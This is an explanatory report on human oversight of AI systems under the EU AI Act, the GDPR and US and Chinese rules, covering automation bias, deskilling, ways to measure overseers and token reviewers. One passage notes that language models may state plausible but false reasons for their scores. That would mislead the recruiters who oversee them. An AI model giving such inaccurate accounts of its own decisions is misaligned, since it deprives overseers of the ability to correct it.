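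International standards are being developed alongside the European ones. ISO/IEC 42105, a draft titled *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is meant for all types of organisation and extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200. Its comment period ended in February 2026. Because it is guidance from outside the EU's system, following it creates no presumption that a product complies with the AI Act. The international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, matters more directly because the European logging draft incorporates parts of it by reference, so a provider will probably need both documents. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June.

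The Commission's guidelines are no further along. A draft of 19 May, open for comment until 23 June, helps companies work out whether a system is high-risk, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the duties to later guidelines. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a tool that screens job applicants remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision. Meanwhile, a team can use the guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, for practical help with Article 14.

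### Three hard cases

A fraud filter that decides in milliseconds acts before anyone can check its decisions. Article 14 does not apply to many banks' filters, because the Act's high-risk entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A welfare agency's filter that suspends benefits is more likely to be high-risk, since the high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits.

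Suppose the agency's filter checks a million payments a month and suspends 5,000 of them (0.5%). At twelve minutes each, reviewing the suspensions would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time employees. Reviewing all one million payments would take more than 1,300 employees. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision in advance, so the agency can concentrate on the suspensions.

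The provider could make the filter hold a payment for a day instead of cancelling it, send every hold to an employee, and alert a supervisor if the number of holds suddenly doubles. The supervisor should be able to change the threshold or go back to last week's version. These measures only work if the harm can be reversed. If a review takes three weeks and the claimant loses their flat in the meantime, reversing the decision will do little to help them.

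**A model's stated reasons may be wrong.** The European Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Language models add to the difficulty because they readily give reasons when asked, and those reasons may be wrong. If a recruiter asks why an applicant scored 62, the model may cite a lack of management experience when a gap in employment actually lowered the score. The explanation sounds sensible, and the recruiter has no way of knowing that it is wrong.

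Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, but they do not need a complete account of how the model works. A false explanation makes correct interpretation harder, so the start-up should leave it out or clearly label it as text that the model wrote afterwards. It can instead show recruiters evidence they can check, such as the CV passage that supports each qualification, the score with the employment gap removed, and the tool's error rate for similar applicants.

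If recruiters in a trial still cannot tell good scores from bad ones, it is not enough for the start-up to say that better explanations are impossible. The phrase "when technically feasible" applies to measures built into the system, but the basic duty to make effective oversight possible has no such exception. On this reading, the start-up would have to choose a simpler model, narrow the tool's task or not sell it for hiring. Providers can argue that overseers' abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and the text is not clear on this point.

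Some AI systems are dangerous to stop suddenly, such as one that controls the pumps in a city's water network. If an operator presses stop and every pump halts, the pressure drops and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks. If the pumps stay at their last setting, the pressure may rise until a pipe bursts. Because Article 14 requires a halt in a safe state, the engineer has to work out which state is safe before building the stop button. Here, the safe state is probably one in which a simple conventional controller keeps the pressure within fixed limits until the operators take over. The controller has to work without the AI system, because the AI system may have failed.

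The safe state can also change from moment to moment. A surgical robot can stop at once while its instrument is outside the body, but in the middle of a cut it may need to hold still or withdraw slowly under the surgeon's control. A stop button is not enough when an operator can't react in time. If the water pressure becomes dangerous after 40 seconds and an operator needs two minutes to understand an alarm, the system also needs automatic limits.

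### Is "effective" too vague?

The Act never defines effective oversight, and critics see this as its main weakness. Auditors can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against thresholds and checklists, but these methods are hard to apply to oversight, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). This is partly because the result depends on people as well as software. A recruiter with ten minutes per application may easily supervise a screening tool that would be impossible to supervise in ten seconds, and the provider must declare compliance before it knows who will use the tool. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) similarly objects that companies need a competent overseer but nobody explains exactly how to provide or enforce such oversight.

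Defenders of the wording can point to the rule that oversight must match a system's risk, autonomy and context. A single definition strict enough to keep a surgical robot safe would be far too strict for many office tools. Courts also have long experience interpreting open terms such as "reasonable care".

This is a good argument against a single numerical threshold, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Proportionality helps a provider decide how much effort to make, but not what result is good enough. The five abilities fill part of that gap, because some failures are plain at any level of risk, such as an override that disappears overnight. The uncertainty is greatest for automation bias and interpretation, because a feature can work perfectly without helping anyone.

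A provider can reduce that uncertainty by setting its own target and testing against it. The start-up could give recruiters 1,000 applications, 100 of them with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of the 100 they catch. If they catch 85 with one screen design and 40 with another, the first design is clearly better. The test doesn't settle whether 85 is enough, and a market surveillance authority could disagree with the start-up's answer. Even so, the start-up would be in a much better position than a competitor that could show only that its system has an override button.

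State law imposes no equivalent general design duty on a vendor that sells only in the United States. Neither Colorado's documentation duty nor California's ADMT rules require every tool for important decisions to have monitoring, override and stop functions. The start-up could therefore sell its screener in Denver without a stop button, as long as it provides the required documentation and employers can still carry out the human review that Colorado requires. China comes somewhat closer to such a duty, because its ethics reviewers consider whether a system can be controlled.

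## The people assigned to oversee, and whether they can do it

A supermarket chain can buy a CV screener with clear scores, useful alarms and a working override, as Article 14 intends, and then give it to somebody who approves everything. Article 26 of the AI Act, which applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, therefore regulates the deployer's side of oversight. The duty rests on the assumption that a suitable person in a suitable position will notice when the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption on recruiters, bankers and doctors, with mostly discouraging results.

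### What Article 26 requires of deployers

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the supermarket chain, a competent overseer knows what the shop jobs involve and what the score measures. An overseer with authority can invite a low-scoring applicant to an interview without asking a manager first. The Act doesn't define support, but it must surely include enough time to read the applications and somebody to call when the scores look strange.

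Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or required qualification. Deployers may decide how to organise their staff to carry out the oversight measures in the provider's instructions. If those instructions require a second recruiter to check a sample of rejections, the chain has to find and pay that recruiter.

Many companies offer an organisation chart as evidence of oversight, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A chart shows who has the job but not whether that person has the training or the time for it. McClune describes senior employees who lost their jobs to AI and came back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. They may well be competent, but it is doubtful that contractors have the authority to overrule the company's new system.

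Deployers must also monitor the system as the instructions describe. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The chain therefore needs someone who can take the screener out of service even in the middle of the Christmas hiring season, and that person is probably not the recruiter who reads the CVs. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following financial services governance rules, but they must still assign suitable overseers.

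Deployers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they start using a high-risk system at the workplace. For a promotion tool, the affected workers are the employees it assesses. Outside applicants are not yet workers, but another paragraph of Article 26 requires the chain to tell them that it uses such a system in decisions about them.

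Some deployers must describe their oversight in writing before they first use a system, as part of an assessment of its impact on fundamental rights. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended Act, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. These deployers must send the results to the market surveillance authority. An ordinary supermarket chain has no such duty, so an inspector may be the first outsider to ask how its oversight works.

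### What the Digital Omnibus left of the literacy duty

Article 4 covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require them to do their best to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

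The Commission originally proposed to relieve companies of this duty and have itself and the member states encourage AI literacy instead. The law firm Taylor Wessing reported that the EU's data protection bodies wanted companies to keep the duty. Legislators kept it but weakened it. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The preamble to the EU's amending regulation explains the change on the grounds that strict obligations did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones.

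A company still breaches Article 4 if it does nothing, but not if it runs a sensible course from which some employees learn little. In 2025, before the change, the European Commission advised that asking staff to read a system's instructions for use might be insufficient. That is still good advice, although the standard is now lower.

The Omnibus did not change Article 26, so the recruiters who oversee the screener must still have the training their task requires. Under the softer standard of Article 4, a shop manager who uses a chatbot to write notices needs only some support in learning about AI, but a deployer would be wrong to apply that standard to its overseers.

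### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the supermarket's situation comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Italy and Germany first added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return or keep money that someone had lent them. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would perform well.

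They then showed 1,411 HR and banking professionals 12 pairs of these "applicants" and asked whom they would hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group decided alone. A second group had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told this third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

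Participants followed the generic model just as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion and say they did not observe automation bias. But a tool can skew hiring overall even if recruiters often reject its advice. If it changes only five choices in a hundred, but all five go against women, the recruiters will feel independent and the company will still hire fewer women.

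A defender of Article 26 could fairly object that these professionals had no training with the tool, no instructions on when to override it and no responsibility for preventing discrimination. Interviews with 13 of the participants partly support this objection. The interviewees asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. But they also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and training will not change that if the company mainly wants to fill jobs quickly.

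### Doctors with a wrong adviser

Researchers can measure errors more precisely in medicine, because they know the correct diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The paper also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, so the Act's competence requirement has some basis.

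Training is a limited safeguard against poor oversight. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which is meant in large part to teach people to check a model's output. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those who received advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not make the doctors safe overseers. A deployer should not treat a course certificate as proof of competence.

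The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, and also if they had a favourable view of AI. A screen that demands written reasons only from recruiters who disagree with the AI also discourages correction by making it take more effort.

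One trial in ordinary care was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments. This is only weak evidence of whether they would have caught a serious error, because the comparison did not depend on planted mistakes.

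### Whether overseers lose their skill

An overseer who starts out competent may not stay competent. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as a signal rather than proof. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain part of the fall.

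A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after its removal. The difference between the first and last figures was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Among experienced doctors, the share barely changed (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%).

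The Norwegian study is prospective and covers more examinations, but it does not refute the Polish one. Given the statistical uncertainty, detection by experienced doctors could still have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in the Polish study. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. The two studies also measured detection differently.

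Reading CVs is quite different from looking for polyps, so neither figure is a basis for predicting what will happen to the supermarket chain's recruiters. As a cheap precaution, the chain could have them assess some applications each month without seeing a score. This would keep them in practice and show how well they judge unaided.

### Green's case against oversight rules

One could read all this as an argument for better training and better tools. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, went further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that rules of this kind can make matters worse. His argument has five steps:

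1. Governments allow algorithms in sensitive decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if that person can judge the algorithm's output and correct its mistakes.
3. Most people cannot do this reliably. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and their overrides can introduce new bias. Explanations do not dependably solve the problem.
4. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that would otherwise be hard to defend.
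5. When something goes wrong, attention shifts to the employee who used the tool and away from those who built or bought it.

Green concludes that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems without fixing them. He would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

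The experiments above support the third step, but people do not fail in every setting. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine cites operators who took over from autonomous cars in time and child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. The article also describes its authors' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. Overseers may do better when they can see for themselves that a system is wrong, as a driver can by watching the road. A recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

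The fourth step is harder to test because it concerns what agencies would have done without the rules. It also applies less well to the AI Act than to a law that relies on oversight alone, because the Act bans some uses outright and does not let oversight make up for a badly trained model.

Green's criticism still applies to Article 26, which specifies the overseer's qualities but not the result of the oversight. A chain could appoint experienced, trained and senior recruiters who catch hardly any errors, and it would be difficult to say which part of the duty it had breached. In a policy brief on the draft Act, Walter (2023) proposed relying on human supervisors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The legislators did not adopt that condition for deployers.

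### What improves oversight

Better interfaces can help, and the evidence for them has improved since Green wrote. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw the model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Neither a bare diagnosis nor a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons improved accuracy significantly. Part of the difference may come from better advice, since the step-by-step version was right in 80% of cases and the bare diagnosis in 75%. Other research has found that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, so a company should test its own display rather than assume that longer reasons are better.

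Another approach is to show overseers which cases need closer checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). The light works only if the checking models don't share the first model's mistake. If all of them misread the same kind of CV, for example, the recruiter will see a green light for a faulty assessment.

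Limits on workload are a simpler measure. A recruiter who has to clear 400 applications in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, however well the interface is designed. If a proper check takes six minutes, the limit should be 70 applications a day. The experimental evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that its effect on automation bias depends on the task. More time does not guarantee better checking, but an overseer cannot check a CV without time to open it. McClune mentions that contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI were fired for having AI do the grading.

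The most convincing reply to Green is to test the person and the system together before relying on either. Swedish researchers did this for breast screening, in a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary reading, and that their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common, so the higher detection rate did not come with a rise in missed cases. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Even so, a health authority with these results knows far more about its oversight than one that knows only its radiologists' qualifications. A supermarket chain could run a much smaller trial in two of its regions.

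Individual overseers cannot see some failures even under ideal conditions. Hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Doctors had not noticed the decline in routine use, Sánchez writes. To a doctor who sees one patient at a time, a weak warning system looks much like a run of difficult cases, so somebody has to check the results across many patients.

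After the experiment with recruiters and bankers, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommended moving from individual oversight to an integrated system, with clear rules for overrides, continuous monitoring of outcomes and data for overseers on their own performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. It also cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their earlier habits, so a company cannot assume that the behaviour it measured in a pilot will last.

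In the supermarket chain, a small group could review the figures every month, including the recruiters' overrides, and have the power to suspend the screener. This would fit well with the deployer's monitoring duty. The group would not replace the recruiters, because the Act requires oversight by natural persons. It also would not fully satisfy Green, because the management that bought the tool would appoint the group, and he wants people outside the organisation to have a say before it starts using the tool.

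### How to measure an overseer

Companies often measure how frequently staff agree with the system, because this is easy to count from the logs. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, also uses this rate as its measure of automation bias. But the agreement rate alone can mislead. Suppose a screening system recommends interviews or rejections for 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 100 of them. One recruiter overrides exactly those 100, while another overrides 100 correct recommendations and leaves every error in place. Both agree with the system 90% of the time, but the first makes no errors and the second makes 200.

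The following measures tell a deployer more:

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Wrong recommendations that the overseer overrides, divided by all wrong recommendations | The deployer must know which ones were wrong |
| Correct advice rejected | Correct recommendations that the overseer overrides, divided by all correct ones | Same |
| Harmful changes of mind | Correct first judgements that the overseer gives up after seeing wrong advice | The overseer must record a judgement before seeing the advice |
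| Gain from working together | Accuracy of person and system together, minus the accuracy of the better one alone | Needs tests of each alone |
| Overrides by group | Override rates for women and men, or for different nationalities | A difference may have a legitimate cause |

*Stuck on Suggestions* recommends counting harmful changes of mind, a measure from the medical literature, because it separates automation bias from other mistakes. If a recruiter would have rejected a good applicant without the machine's advice, the machine did not cause the error.

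In daily work, nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. A deployer can mix in test cases with known answers, or have experienced recruiters assess a random sample without seeing the score. Random samples have to be large. If the screener is wrong about 2% of applicants, a sample of 500 will contain about ten errors, too few to distinguish a recruiter who usually catches half of them from one who usually catches 70%. Test cases solve this problem, but their errors must resemble those the system really makes, because recruiters easily spot absurd scores and a good result on them proves very little.

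### When the machine is more accurate than the reviewer

Oversight has an obvious purpose when the person is better at the task than the AI, but this is becoming less common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to bring a gain when people were better than the AI and a loss when the AI was better.

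Most of those experiments used older systems, but *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with GPT-4. On difficult cases, doctors with access to the model scored 76%, doctors with only conventional resources scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. In the 2026 radiology experiment, step-by-step explanations helped doctors do better than unaided doctors, but that does not show that they did better than the AI alone.

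AI systems can now be far more accurate than the professionals who might oversee them. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

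Suppose such a physician reviews the system's diagnoses. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that the physician overrides, *f* the share of those overrides that lead to the right diagnosis, and *s* the share of correct diagnoses that the physician wrongly overrides. The review then changes overall accuracy by

(1 − *a*) × *d* × *f* − *a* × *s*.

Suppose *a* is 83%, and the physician notices half the system's errors and finds the right answer in 36% of those cases. The review then adds about 3.1 percentage points before counting any harm. It does more harm than good if the physician wrongly overrides more than 3.7% of the system's correct diagnoses. For the emergency cases, the same assumptions give a limit of 5.9%. Microsoft's figures compare physicians with the system and do not show how well physicians would review its diagnoses. The 36% may also be too high for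 the cases the system got wrong.

A hospital rule that doctors must never override a high-risk AI system would be hard to reconcile with Article 26, because an overseer who may not reject an output has no real authority. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires doctors to override the system whenever they disagree with it, so the hospital can leave them the power to override and change when they use it.

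An override makes most sense when the doctor has information that the system lacked. The patient may have mentioned a new symptom in the corridor, or the blood sample may belong to someone else. A doctor can know this without being the better diagnostician. An override is also useful when conditions differ from those in which the system performed well. For example, a hospital's new laboratory equipment may report results in units the system does not expect, and an accuracy of 83% in simulated cases does not measure how the system handles that error.

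When a doctor merely disagrees with the machine's diagnosis, overriding it is usually unwise. Ordering another test or asking a specialist is often better, since it can catch an error without discarding a correct answer, but it takes time and money. In an emergency, when there may not be time, the hospital could tell its staff to begin the treatment that would do the least harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

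Even an accurate prediction may not settle what to do. A system may correctly predict that an operation would prolong a patient's life, but the patient may prefer a shorter life at home. In lending, researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, argue that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Hiring has even fewer right answers. Even if the screener accurately predicts which applicants will stay longest, a recruiter may choose someone who will leave after two years but run the shop well until then. A more accurate screener would not remove the need for that override, because the recruiter is correcting the goal the company gave it.

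## Decisions about individuals and the right to human review

The overseers discussed so far act for the company and decide for themselves when to step in. Laws on automated decisions instead protect the people affected, such as rejected job applicants. An applicant may be able to ask a person to review the case if a machine made the decision or strongly shaped it. But if a person took a real part in the decision, it may fall outside the law, and the applicant then has no special rights. A company therefore has an incentive to overstate what its recruiters do before a rejection and to limit what they must do afterwards.

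### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a loan or a job application will normally qualify. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* by the law firm Bristows, the article is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

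A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person approves it. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a bank cannot avoid the rules on such decisions by paying a clerk to press "confirm" on every refusal. The clerk must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic.

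Later that year, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, made Article 22 even harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a poor score for a woman who was then refused a loan. The Court held that the score itself was the decision because the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains. Treating only the lender's refusal as the decision would have left the score outside Article 22 and created "a risk of circumventing" it, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Responsibility for the decision would then have rested with a person at the lender who knew little about how the score worked, rather than with SCHUFA, which did know.

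The Court asked whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score, but set no percentage. The facts would probably be close to those of the SCHUFA case if a supermarket chain's recruiters rejected 97% of applicants with a score below 50, but probably not if they interviewed a third of those applicants. SCHUFA sells scores as its own business, whereas the vendor of a CV screener usually processes the data on the chain's instructions, so the chain would remain responsible for the decision.

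### "Materially influence" in Colorado

Colorado's law covers far more decisions, because it applies even when software does not replace a human decision-maker. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the ADMT Act, covers technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans or education. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The Act exempts software used solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review. A tool that only condenses CVs is therefore exempt, but the Act probably covers it once it adds a score that recruiters use.

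The Act lets the attorney general define "material influence" more precisely. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page dates the first draft of the rules to 11 August 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted a revised text on 19 November, but that it was not yet final on 3 December.

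The adopted text, as Staney quotes it, presumes that a tool's ranking, score, classification or recommendation of a person materially influenced the employer's decision if the employer looked at it before or while making that decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. One example in the rules is a hiring manager who sees each candidate's score but also reviews work samples and interviews everyone. That manager can probably rebut the presumption by producing evidence of the review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on the list cannot.

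Careful interviews with ten finalists are not evidence that anyone reviewed the other 90 applicants if nobody opened their CVs. An employer that wants to stay outside the Act would need to show that someone independently reviewed each applicant it rejects, including those the ranking eliminated on the first day.

Business groups attacked the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft confused correlation with causation. The draft presumed that the output had influenced the decision if the reviewer had seen the output and the decision was consistent with it. A careful reviewer who independently reached the same result would therefore trigger the presumption, and this would happen more often with a more accurate tool. The objection was a good one.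 The adopted text, as Staney quotes it, presumes influence once the employer has reviewed the output, but it still lists a decision that contradicts the output as evidence in the employer's favor. This could tempt an employer to override a few correct scores to create such evidence. Notes on what the recruiter read, and for how long, would be better evidence and would harm nobody.

SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the US securities industry, argued that using software to select cases for human review should not count as material influence. Whether that is right depends on what happens to the cases that are not selected. If a bank approves them all, the software has not denied anyone. If an employer sends 300 of 1,000 job applications to its recruiters and rejects the rest, the software has effectively rejected 700 applications.

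### Replacing a human decision in California

California's regulations have the narrowest definition of the three. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, analyses it alongside anything else relevant to the case, and has the power to decide differently as a result.

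An earlier draft of the rules from the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that, without those words, a company can use a scoring tool and stay outside the ADMT rules as long as its staff are sufficiently involved in the decision. For example, a tool falls outside California's rules if a recruiter reads the CV, understands the score, gives it considerable weight and then decides. In Colorado, the same score would probably still count as a material influence.

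A token reviewer who looks only at the score fails California's test, which requires analysing other information too. But California has no presumption like Colorado's and sets no minimum time for a review. A company can write a convincing job description for its reviewers, and an investigator would then have to find out what they do in practice.

The regulations also exempt many smaller companies. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no size threshold and includes non-profits. The law firm Littler lists seven kinds of employment decision that California counts as significant: hiring, allocation of work, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension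 and termination.

### Article 24 in China

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law also uses the word "solely", but only for the right to refuse a decision. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, they may demand an explanation, and they may refuse the decision if the organisation made it solely by automated means. The law does not say how much a human reviewer must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated, so on its wording a token reviewer might defeat the right to refuse.

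Having such a reviewer would not free the organisation from its other duties as easily. Automated decision-making must be transparent and its results fair, and organisations may not use it to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. They must also assess its effect on personal information before they start and keep the assessment for at least three years. An inspector could use that assessment to ask what the reviewer was supposed to contribute.

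### Two exemptions in the EU AI Act

A system in one of the AI Act's listed high-risk uses can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Article 6(3) allows this for systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or carry out preparatory tasks. Software that turns scanned CVs into searchable text should qualify.

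A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring someone's suitability for a job from personal data is profiling. A vendor of such a screener therefore cannot use the exemption for systems that merely prepare a human decision, even if the customer adds a human reviewer. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system.

Under Article 50(4), an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. It need not do so if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The article does not specify how thorough the review must be, so skimming 200 articles an hour may arguably be enough. The requirement for editorial responsibility is a better safeguard, since a publisher that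 wants to omit the label has to take responsibility for any mistakes.

### Human intervention in the EU

When a company bases a solely automated decision on a contract or on consent, Article 22 gives the person the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, that statute must provide suitable safeguards. The company normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complicated or numerous requests. According to the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer must be able to change the decision and should consider everything relevant, including anything the person has added.

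People need to know how a company reached a decision in order to contest it. In one case, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract on the basis of an automated credit check. The CJEU held in 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough. If the company says the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

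In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI and has not become law. It would replace the wording about a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. It would also settle a dispute over the contract exception. Some regulators and lawyers consider an automated decision unnecessary for a contract if a person could have made it, but under the proposal that would no longer matter. A bank could then automate loan decisions with less legal risk, while customers would keep their right to human intervention, so reviews after the decision would become more important.

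### Stronger rights for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, gives more protection to couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. Its rights to an explanation and a review cover decisions that an automated system made or supported, so a platform cannot avoid them by adding a token reviewer.

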